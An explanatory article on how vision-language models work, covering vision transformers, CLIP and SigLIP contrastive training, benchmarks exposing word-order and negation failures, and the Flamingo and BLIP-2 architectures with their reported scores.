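# How vision-language models work, from CLIP to GPT-4V, and where they still fail

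## What a vision-language model is and what it is asked to do

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and scores or produces text. A user can give one a photograph and ask for a description, or give it a page of a bank statement and ask about one of the figures. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides modern systems into three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A language model, the kind of program behind text chatbots, writes the answer. A connector passes the encoder's output to the language model in a form it can process.

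The field took its present shape in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image but cannot write. Flamingo (2022), BLIP-2, LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V (all 2023) generate text, and later models reuse many of the parts that these systems introduced.

### One photograph, three tasks

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, includes several kinds of text about a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The photograph shows people standing around a black sport utility vehicle in an underground car park, among suitcases and backpacks. The texts illustrate the three tasks that matter most here.

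Captioning means describing an image without being given a question about it. The photograph comes with five human captions, which differ a good deal. One describes people trying to fit all their luggage into an SUV, another mentions a public garage and a trip, and a third calls the vehicle a van. Because an image can have many acceptable captions, the usual score, CIDEr, measures how closely a model's wording agrees with several human captions of the same image. CIDEr scores can exceed 100.

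In visual question answering, or VQA, the model gets a question as well as an image. For the car park image, one question is what type of vehicle it shows, and the answer is a black SUV. Answers are usually a word, a phrase or a short sentence, so they are easier to mark than captions. VQA accuracy measures how often a model's answers agree with people's answers to the same questions.

Following an instruction about an image is the broadest of the tasks, because the request settles the form of the output as well as its content. A user might want every object in the car park described in detail, or might ask what challenges the people face. In the sample answer to that last request, they have to fit several suitcases and backpacks into one car. (A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the sample answers from the captions and the positions of the objects, without the photograph.)

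A model can do well at VQA and still fail to give a detailed answer when asked for one. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) show InstructBLIP, a 2023 descendant of BLIP-2, a picture and ask it to explain in detail whether the picture is unusual. It replies only "yes", which might earn full marks as a VQA answer.

The three tasks do not need separate models. In *Qwen-VL*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested one model on captioning and VQA by changing the text next to the image. The text was a request for a description in English for captioning, and a question followed by the word "Answer" for VQA. In both tasks, the model receives an image and some text and produces more text.

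### From pixels to vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Most image encoders in current use are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, presented at Google. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches with sides of P pixels, gives

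N = HW / P²

patches. For a common size, 224 by 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches, N is 256. Each patch then holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and a trained matrix converts them into one vector, of 1,024 numbers in the "Large" version of the network. The encoder adds a second trained vector that marks the patch's position, since nothing else in the input records where the patch came from. It also puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence to stand for the image as a whole, so 257 vectors go into the main body of the network.

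That body is a transformer, and its central operation is attention, which updates each vector with information from others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as follows. Trained matrices compute a query, a key and a value from the vectors. The query works like a search term, the key like a label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To update one vector, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results), which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, so that long vectors do not produce extreme scores. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights:

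Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first patch contributes most to the result.

When queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, attention is called self-attention. In the car park photograph, it lets the vector for a patch of tyre take in information from the patches that show the rest of the vehicle. A Large vision transformer repeats this through 24 layers, and after each attention step a small network processes each vector separately.

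Patch size and resolution limit how much detail reaches the model. One backpack in the photograph spans about a tenth of the image's width and a fifth of its height, according to the printed coordinates. With 14-pixel patches, it covers an area of fewer than six patches at a resolution of 224 pixels and about 22 at 448. The extra detail takes much more computation because self-attention compares every vector with every other. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of patches by four and the number of comparisons by sixteen.

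Vision transformers also need a great deal of training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. The vision transformer matched or overtook them when it was trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

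### How the language model writes, and where the image comes in

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model on enormous amounts of text to raise the probability of the token that came next.

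The language model also uses self-attention, but a mask blocks each position from drawing on later positions. Otherwise, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

An image enters as one more thing to condition on. In the notation of Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, simplified to a single image x, the probability of a text y is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

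so every token depends on the image and on all the tokens before it. For the car park, "The vehicle is a black" might continue with "SUV", "van" or "cat", and the image should move probability towards the first.

Designers have two main ways to do this. One is cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. If the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image, the vector for the word "vehicle" can take in information from the patches that show the SUV. Flamingo adds cross-attention layers to a language model. The other way, used by BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL, is to convert the image into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors, and place them in the sequence with the text. The language model's existing self-attention layers then combine information from the words and the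 image.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and freezing

The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them. Training repeatedly computes an output, measures its error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Pretraining is the first long training run, on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, pretrained on 303 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses.

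Engineers can also freeze part of a model, which means leaving its parameters unchanged while other parts train. The error signal still travels back through the frozen part, so a connector can adapt to a frozen language model. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses freezing to save computation and to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Its connector has 188 million parameters, while the largest complete model has about 12 billion. Training that model took under nine days on a single machine with 16 graphics processors.

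A frozen language model trained only on text cannot adjust to images, so the connector must do all the adapting. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's one-word replies partly to freezing. Its developers kept the language model frozen during instruction tuning, so only the small connector could influence the length of its answers.

### The systems before 2021

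Neural captioning systems of the mid-2010s joined a convolutional network for the image to a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time. Around the same time, the original VQA dataset gave researchers a common test made up of human questions and answers about images. Vo describes the architectures of this period as engineered for one task and trained on fairly small datasets. ViLBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, were closer to later models. They processed image and text in separate transformer streams that exchanged information by cross-attention, and they were pretrained on general image-text pairs. However, their image vectors came from object detectors trained on hand-labelled boxes, and each new task still required fine-tuning on its own labelled examples.

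These systems were all limited by their dependence on labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP paper, point out that a vision system trained on a fixed list of categories needs new labelled data for anything off the list. COCO and Visual Genome, two of the main hand-labelled collections, had roughly 100,000 training photos each. CLIP trained on 400 million images from the internet, paired with text that already accompanied them, so nobody had to label them. Alayrac and colleagues (2022) raised the same problem with fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned system on the VQA v2 test had used 444,000 task-specific examples, and they wanted a model that could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

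### Six model families

The survey *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) calls the period of Flamingo and LLaVA an exploration phase, in which the main problem was how to connect an image encoder to a language model at all. The table shows how different models did this. "ViT-L/14" is a Large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches. The "queries" in some connectors are trained vectors that collect information from the image by cross-attention, and the number of queries sets the number of visual tokens the connector outputs.

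| Model | Year, maker | Image encoder | Connector | Language model | Parts trained | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021, OpenAI | ResNet (convolutional) or vision transformer | None; a linear projection from each encoder into a shared space | Text transformer that encodes but does not write | Everything, from scratch | Yes |
| Flamingo | 2022, DeepMind | NFNet-F6 (convolutional) | Perceiver Resampler (64 visual tokens) and new cross-attention layers | Chinchilla, up to 70 billion parameters | Connector only | No |
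| BLIP-2 | 2023, Salesforce | ViT-L/14 from CLIP or ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP | Q-Former with 32 queries, then a linear layer | OPT or FlanT5 | Connector only | Yes |
| LLaVA | 2023, University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University | ViT-L/14 from CLIP | One linear layer (two layers in LLaVA-1.5) | Vicuna | Connector, then connector and language model | Yes |
| Qwen-VL | 2023, Alibaba | ViT-bigG from OpenCLIP | One cross-attention layer with 256 queries | Qwen-7B | Encoder and connector; then everything; then connector and language model | Yes |
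| GPT-4V | 2023, OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | No |

The last row has gaps because OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size and training method in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) adds only that the model was first trained to predict the next word on a mixture of text and image data, then trained further on human preferences.

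Later Qwen models were trained differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three parts, but its developers froze the encoder and language model only for a short first stage, while they trained the connector. They then trained all three parts together on about two trillion tokens. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3-VL, was trained natively on sequences that interleave text, images and video.

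## How CLIP puts images and text in one space

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its whole input into a single vector, called an embedding. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own text together and pushes the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL reuse image encoders trained this way, so the training also shaped what information those systems receive from an image.

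### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of N images, each paired with the text that accompanied it online. The image encoder turns each image into one vector. The text encoder, a 12-layer transformer, also turns each text into one vector, using its output at a marker placed after the last word. Its attention is masked, as in a language model, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The marker comes after all the words, so its output can draw on the whole text.

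The two encoders may produce vectors with different numbers of entries, so a trained matrix on each side projects them to a common size, which is 768 entries in the ViT-L/14 version. CLIP then normalises each vector by dividing it by its magnitude, so every embedding has magnitude 1. The dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding then equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

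Computing the cosine of every image with every text gives an N by N table called the similarity matrix. The N true pairs lie on its diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. CLIP divides every cosine by a temperature τ and applies softmax along each row, which gives the probability that each text belongs to that row's image. It also applies softmax down each column to get the probability that each image belongs to that column's text.

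The penalty for each choice is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and text j, the full loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm is for picking the text that matches an image, and the right-hand one is for picking the image that matches a text. The loss is called symmetric because it averages the two directions.

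If a batch has three image-text pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.30 for each match and 0.20 for each mismatch, dividing by CLIP's initial temperature of 0.07 gives scores of 4.29 and 2.86. For each image, softmax raises e to these scores, so the matching text gets a probability of 72.7 / (72.7 + 17.4 + 17.4) = 0.68. The loss for that image is −ln 0.68, or 0.39. Every image and text has the same loss, so the loss for the batch is also 0.39.

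Training adjusts the temperature along with the other parameters, but the cosines are never multiplied by more than 100. At that scale, the same cosines give scores of 30 and 20, the right text gets a probability above 0.999, and the loss is almost zero. The probability also depends on batch size. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, and with that many texts to choose from, the same cosines give the right one a probability of about 1 in 7,900 at the starting temperature and 0.40 at the maximum scale.

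Only the differences between cosines affect this loss, so a photograph and its caption can match well even when their embeddings don't point in nearly the same direction, as is the case in practice. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, describe a "modality gap", in which image and text embeddings stay in separate regions of the shared space throughout training. They also found that much of the space contributes little. When they removed 164 of the 768 dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14, the share of ImageNet pictures with the right label among the model's five best guesses fell from 91.2% to 91.1%. Removing 164 dimensions at random lowered it to 89.3%.

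### The data, and why CLIP does not write captions

Radford and colleagues gathered their 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They also included common two-word phrases, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. No query could contribute more than 20,000 pairs, which kept popular subjects from dominating the dataset. YFCC100M, an existing collection of 100 million photographs, was a poor substitute. Many of its titles were automatic file names, and only 15 million photographs had a title or description in ordinary English.

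CLIP's researchers first trained an image encoder and a text transformer together to predict the caption of each image. This system learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occurred in the text, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"). The researchers attributed the difficulty to the variety of text that appears with images, since the same photograph might come with a description, a joke or a comment. They then kept the bag-of-words text encoding but trained the system to match whole texts to images instead of predicting words. This contrastive task made learning another four times more efficient.

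The saving in compute mattered because, even with the contrastive loss, the largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs. But training a model to predict each word in turn encourages it to track word order, while training it to pick out a whole text from a batch may not. The word-order tests below show the drawback of this choice.

### Classifying images without training examples

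A model performs a task zero-shot when it gets no examples of that task and no further training for it. To classify an image zero-shot, a user writes one short text for each category, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP embeds the texts and the image, and the predicted category is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. The text embeddings serve as the classifier, so the user can compute them once and reuse them for every image. To change the categories, the user only has to write new texts.

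The wording of the category text affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare category name can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a set of pet photographs means a dog. Putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences for each category added another 3.5 points.

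With these methods, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021. This matched the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP used. The best earlier zero-shot system, from 2017, had reached 11.5%, though Radford and colleagues caution that it used far less data and computation. On 16 of 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50 features. But it was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

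CLIP's robustness was more surprising than its headline score. Classifiers trained on ImageNet usually do worse on pictures from other sources, such as sketches, video frames or household objects in odd positions. On seven such collections, a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet's test images. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and these collections by up to 75%.

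Radford and colleagues then trained a classifier on CLIP's image features using the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly, so most of the gain was specific to images like ImageNet's. The experiment does not show why zero-shot CLIP is robust, because CLIP's training data were also much larger and more varied than ImageNet.

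### SigLIP scores each pair separately

CLIP's softmax has a practical drawback. Each probability depends on a total over a whole row or column of the similarity matrix, so the processors that share a batch must exchange all their embeddings. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the choice among N texts with a yes-or-no question about every pair. Their model, SigLIP, uses the loss

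L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t sᵢⱼ + b) ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatch, t is a trained scale that starts at 10, and b is a trained bias that starts at −10. At the start of training, a pair with a cosine of 0.30 gets a score of 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, which the function σ turns into a probability of 0.0009. Such a low starting guess is sensible, since only one text in a batch of 32,768 belongs to any given image. Without the bias, the mismatches would dominate the first updates. (To classify an image among several categories, users normally still apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes.)

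Because each pair contributes its own term to the loss, the processors can work through the matrix in blocks without holding all of it in memory. Four of Google's TPU chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with SigLIP and 2,048 with CLIP. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that accuracy levelled off at about 32,000.

With the same training data and small batches, the sigmoid model clearly beat the softmax model. The gap shrank as batches grew, but the softmax model did not overtake the sigmoid model even at its peak, which required batches of 98,000 pairs. SigLIP's lead over the original CLIP in the table below is therefore probably due more to its data and longer training than to its loss. SigLIP trained on 40 billion examples, counting repeats, and CLIP on about 13 billion.

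*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the pairwise loss and added tasks that depend on details within the image. A text decoder, used only during training, writes captions, predicts a box around the region that a phrase describes, and describes the region inside a given box. Captioning, which CLIP's designers had dropped as a main objective, returned as a side task. In the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learns to reproduce features computed by a slowly updated copy of itself. From a small crop, it predicts the copy's features for the whole image. When half the patches are hidden, it predicts the copy's features for the hidden patches.

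The training data cover 109 languages, and 90% of the image-text pairs come from English web pages. One variant, NaFlex, processes images at close to their original proportions instead of squashing them into a square, which helps with documents at low resolution.

The table compares "Large"-size encoders that cut the image into 256 patches. Scores are percentages. For the last column, Tschannen and colleagues trained a small new decoder on top of each frozen encoder to draw a box around an object described in words.

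| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, zero-shot | Finding the COCO image for a caption | Locating a described object (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 75.5 | 69.9 | 36.5 | 65.2 |
| SigLIP (2023) | 80.5 | 77.9 | 51.2 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 82.5 | 83.0 | 54.7 | 86.0 |

SigLIP 2 improves on SigLIP most at locating objects, by nearly 19 points, which Tschannen and colleagues attribute to the decoder tasks. When they attached the encoders to Gemma 2, a small Google language model, SigLIP 2 gave better results than SigLIP at every size and resolution they tried.

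Open vision-language models have replaced CLIP's own encoder with newer ones. Google's PaliGemma used SigLIP, and Alibaba's later Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2.

### Dog bites man, man bites dog

Suppose a batch contains a photograph captioned "dog bites man". The other 32,767 captions mostly concern unrelated things such as cars, kitchens and football matches. An encoder that uses only the words "dog", "man" and "bites", in any order, can pick out the right caption with a low loss. Word order would matter only if "man bites dog" were in the same batch. Even if CLIP's 400 million training pairs included exactly one such reversed caption, random shuffling would put the two in the same batch about once in 12,000 passes through the data, and CLIP's training made only 32 passes.

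The SigLIP experiments support this. Zhai and colleagues discarded most of the mismatched pairs in each batch and compared ways of choosing which to keep. Keeping only the hardest almost preserved the model's quality, while keeping only the easiest did not work at all. Most of what a model learns from mismatches comes from the difficult ones, and a random batch almost never contains one kind of difficult mismatch, captions with the same words in a different order.

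*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests this consequence with 400 hand-made examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One caption might put a tree inside a shopping cart, and the other the cart inside the tree. The text score counts an example as correct if the model picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

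| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

CLIP did worse than guessing on two of the three scores. This can happen when a model prefers one of the two images whatever the caption, because it then gets one choice right and the other wrong every time. The contrastive objective cannot be the only cause, because Thrush and colleagues also tested models that let image and text exchange information through attention, and none of them beat chance on the group score.

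Winoground is also small, and it tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. In many of them, the model chooses between a true caption and the same caption with two parts swapped, so guessing scores 50%. On captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door", where the swap exchanges the adjectives, CLIP scored 62%. It averaged 56% on spatial relations such as "behind" and 61% on verbs such as "eating". Most models also lost little accuracy when the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in ordinary retrieval tests, in which a model has to find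 the right caption for an image among thousands. Standard tests had not revealed the problem because models could do well on them, as on the training objective, without using word order.

To supply the mismatches missing from the batch, they fine-tuned CLIP with closely similar images and reordered versions of the true captions. This significantly improved its accuracy on relations and attributes.

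#### When the words alone give the answer

Swapped captions have a weakness of their own, because many of them are nonsense. A language model that never receives the image can reject "the grass is eating the horse". Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, found that models of this kind could largely solve ARO. (Question-answering benchmarks have had the same trouble with answers that people can guess from the question.)

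Lin and colleagues also scored captions by the probability that a caption-writing model would produce them for the image. This gave near-perfect results on ARO and poor ones on Winoground, where both captions describe a real picture. Their correction divides out the caption's general likelihood:

score = P(text | image) / P(text)^α

where α lies between 0, which makes no correction, and 1, which makes the full one. It improved results on Winoground.

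SugarCrepe, a later test, makes this shortcut harder to use because its wrong captions, written by a language model, sound natural. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, for example, the wrong caption says they are cooking there. A model that relies on what people usually do in kitchens will choose the wrong caption.

This flaw in ARO weakens the evidence from high scores much more than from low ones. A model may score high because it can tell which sentences are plausible, and part of the improvement from training on reordered captions could come from the same ability. CLIP's low score is still informative, since CLIP failed a test that a model could pass without the image.

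#### The encoders keep more than the comparison uses

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, located the failure more precisely. They first had CLIP choose between the true caption for a computer-generated scene of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and one with the colours swapped. It was right 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the dataset, which is close to chance.

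The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour from a single embedding. On the CLEVR scenes, these were 96% accurate on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. Chance is about 12%, but a fairer baseline is the accuracy on embeddings from encoders deliberately trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects, which was 66% for images and 85% for text. The evidence that embeddings link colours to objects is therefore stronger for the image encoder than for the text encoder.

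Each embedding records which colour goes with which object, but this information is lost when CLIP compares image with text. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered some of it by applying a single trained matrix to the text embeddings, without changing either encoder, which improved results on ARO and SugarCrepe. Vision-language models that use CLIP only as an image encoder may avoid this loss, because they don't use CLIP's text encoder or cosine similarity. They can still inherit other weaknesses, such as the image encoder assigning almost the same vector to some pairs of visibly different pictures.

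Negation causes a similar failure, even in newer encoders. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP and SigLIP models give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" embeddings that are hard to tell apart. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a photograph, so the training data contain few such contrasts.

### Long captions

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or three to four sentences, and most of its training captions were much shorter. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that the encoder also uses this limited space poorly. They put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions. The added sentences gave no information about the image, but they made every model tested worse at finding the right one. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 declined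 most, sometimes after a single added sentence. When the researchers instead swapped the two original sentences, SigLIP 2 also had the largest drop, at 8.5 points.

A larger window does not fix this. Long-CLIP, a 2024 version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, accepts 248 tokens. On DOCCI, a set of 5,000 images with detailed descriptions, its accuracy in finding the right image fell by 17.1 points when Lavoie and colleagues deleted the first sentence of each description. Some of that loss is expected, because the first sentence usually summarises the picture. Swapping the first and fourth sentences gives better evidence, because it removes no information and still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

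Lavoie and colleagues trace the problem to the captions used for fine-tuning. Long captions, whether written by people or language models, tend to open with a summary that is usually enough on its own to match the image. In Long-CLIP, the average cosine similarity between an image and its caption's first sentence was 0.320, against 0.308 for the full caption. The model could reduce its loss without learning to use the later sentences, much as CLIP could without learning word order.

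DeBias-CLIP trains on each full caption and also on a shortened one. The shortened caption omits the summary, keeps a random selection of the other sentences in random order, and often starts with padding so that the words fall later in the window. On Urban1k, a test with 1,000 city scenes, CLIP ranked the right image first for 53.4% of captions, Long-CLIP for 79.5% and DeBias-CLIP for 93.0%. Omitting the summary produced most of the gain over Long-CLIP.

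After this training, swapping the first and fourth sentences on DOCCI lowered the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. The same training helped SigLIP and SigLIP 2 less. Swapping the sentences still lowered their scores by 6.1 and 6.5 points, which suggests that the bias towards early words from their original training is hard to remove afterwards.

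## How Flamingo and BLIP-2 connect an image encoder to a frozen language model

CLIP can only rank captions or answers it is given, whereas language models can write their own. By 2022 the strongest language models had tens of billions of parameters, so training one from scratch on images as well as text was very expensive. Continuing to train an existing model on images cost less but risked catastrophic forgetting.

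Flamingo (2022) and BLIP-2 (2023) freeze an existing image encoder and an existing language model and train only a connector between them. Flamingo's connector feeds image information into new layers inside the language model, while BLIP-2's connector puts 32 visual tokens in front of the text.

A connector can be large even when the models it joins are frozen. In the biggest Flamingo model, the frozen language model has 70 billion parameters and the frozen image encoder has 435 million, while the trained connector has about 10 billion. Training the connector took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips.

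### From an image to 64 visual tokens

DeepMind trained Flamingo's image encoder, NFNet-F6, with the same contrastive loss as CLIP, then discarded the text encoder and froze the image encoder. Its final stage outputs a grid of vectors, each covering a region of the image, which Flamingo flattens into a list. For a video, the encoder processes each sampled frame separately, so the list grows with the length of the clip.

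The Perceiver Resampler converts any number of image features into 64 vectors. It is a six-layer transformer with 194 million parameters, and it starts from 64 trained vectors that are the same for every image. In each layer, an attention step computes queries from these vectors, and keys and values from both the image features and the vectors themselves. Each vector therefore gathers a weighted mixture of information from the entire image, which a small network then processes.

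After six layers, the 64 vectors are the visual tokens that the language model receives, whether the input was a photograph or an eight-second clip. This reduces computation in the later steps, because each word is compared with only 64 keys, regardless of the size of the encoder's output.

### Cross-attention layers that start at zero

The frozen language model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, has 80 layers. Flamingo inserts 12 new blocks among them, one before the first layer and one before every seventh layer after that. In each new block, the text draws on the visual tokens by cross-attention, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result.

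Layers in a transformer add their output to their input instead of replacing it. If h is the vector for a word as it enters a new block, and v stands for the visual tokens, the block computes

h′ = h + tanh(α) × CrossAttention(h, v)

h″ = h′ + tanh(β) × FeedForward(h′)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0. Each block has its own trained numbers α and β, which start at 0, so at the start of training both added terms are zero and h″ equals h. The next frozen layer receives the same vector it would have received without the new block, so Flamingo starts with the same next-word probabilities as Chinchilla, whatever the picture.

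The block can learn even while it adds nothing, because the slope of tanh at 0 is 1. A small change in α would add a little of the cross-attention output, so the error signal reaches α and training shifts it in whichever direction lowers the error. The cross-attention weights get no signal on the first update, since their effect is multiplied by zero, but they start to change as soon as α does. When α reaches 0.5, the block adds 46% of its cross-attention output to the word's vector.

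In a small version of Flamingo with a new block before every layer, the gates quickly moved away from 0 at all depths and tended to be larger in later layers. The Flamingo paper cautions against reading much into this, because the size of the signal before the gate may also change with depth.

### Each word attends to one image

When a prompt contains several images with text between them, Flamingo's mask lets each word attend only to the visual tokens of the most recent image before it. For example, if a prompt has a captioned photograph of a cat followed by a captioned photograph of elephants, then in the new layers the words of the second caption can draw on the elephant photograph but not on the cat photograph.

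The cat photograph can still affect the second caption indirectly. The model's representations of the first caption's words include information from the photograph, and the language model's own self-attention layers let later words draw on earlier ones. Any information not captured in those representations is unavailable to the rest of the text.

The mask also lets the new layers work the same way however many images a prompt contains. With 32 images there are 2,048 visual tokens, but each word still attends to only 64. Alayrac and colleagues tested a version in which words could attend to all earlier images, and it did clearly worse, possibly because its cross-attention input didn't mark which tokens came from which image. Numbering the images did not reliably fix the problem when the number of images differed between training and use.

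### Web pages as training data

Few-shot learning means doing a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Large language models could already do this with text. To do it with images, a model has to handle sequences that alternate images and text, where the earlier pairs show what kind of text should follow the last image. A dataset of single captioned images contains no such sequences.

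DeepMind therefore collected M3W, a dataset of about 43 million web pages with the images kept in their original positions in the text. Training used a random sequence of 256 tokens from each page and up to the first five images in that sequence. A travel page with four photographs, each followed by a comment, has much the same form as a few-shot prompt.

Web pages do not indicate which image a sentence describes. For example, "This is my dog!" may appear above or below the photo of the dog. During training, Flamingo matched all the text on a page to either the previous image or the next one, choosing at random with equal probability for each page, so it often paired a sentence with the wrong image. Choosing at random worked slightly better than always using the previous image or always using the next.

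Flamingo also trained on individually captioned items: 1.8 billion images with short web descriptions, 312 million with longer ones, and 27 million short videos. For every training example, the objective was to predict the next token of the text given the images.

Alayrac and colleagues tested few-shot learning with prompts made of solved examples. For VQA, each example was an image, a question and its answer, and the prompt ended with a new image and question. Although no training sequence had more than five images, accuracy kept rising as prompts grew to 32 examples. The mask helps to explain this, since each new layer handles the 32nd image exactly as it handles the first.

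### What Flamingo scored

The table gives Flamingo's 2022 results by model size and number of examples in the prompt. VQAv2 scores are percentages and COCO scores are CIDEr.

| Model | VQAv2, 0 examples | 4 | 32 | COCO, 0 examples | 4 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-3B | 49.2 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 99.0 |
| Flamingo-9B | 51.8 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 79.4 | 93.1 | 106.3 |
| Flamingo-80B | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 |

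The best fine-tuned systems of the time scored 80.2 on VQAv2 and 143.3 on COCO, after training on 444,000 and 500,000 examples respectively. Flamingo-80B fell well short of both scores with 32 examples. On VQAv2, it gained more from the examples than the smaller models did, improving by 11.3 points compared with 7.9 for Flamingo-3B.

The prompt for the zero-example scores still contained two examples of the task with the images removed, so the model received samples of the expected wording. With only one such example, the model tended to produce text too similar to it.

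DeepMind also used VQAv2 and COCO, along with three other benchmarks, while designing the model, which may have inflated the scores. The eleven benchmarks it did not use during design are a better test. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned system on six of the sixteen benchmarks, and four of those six were among the eleven.

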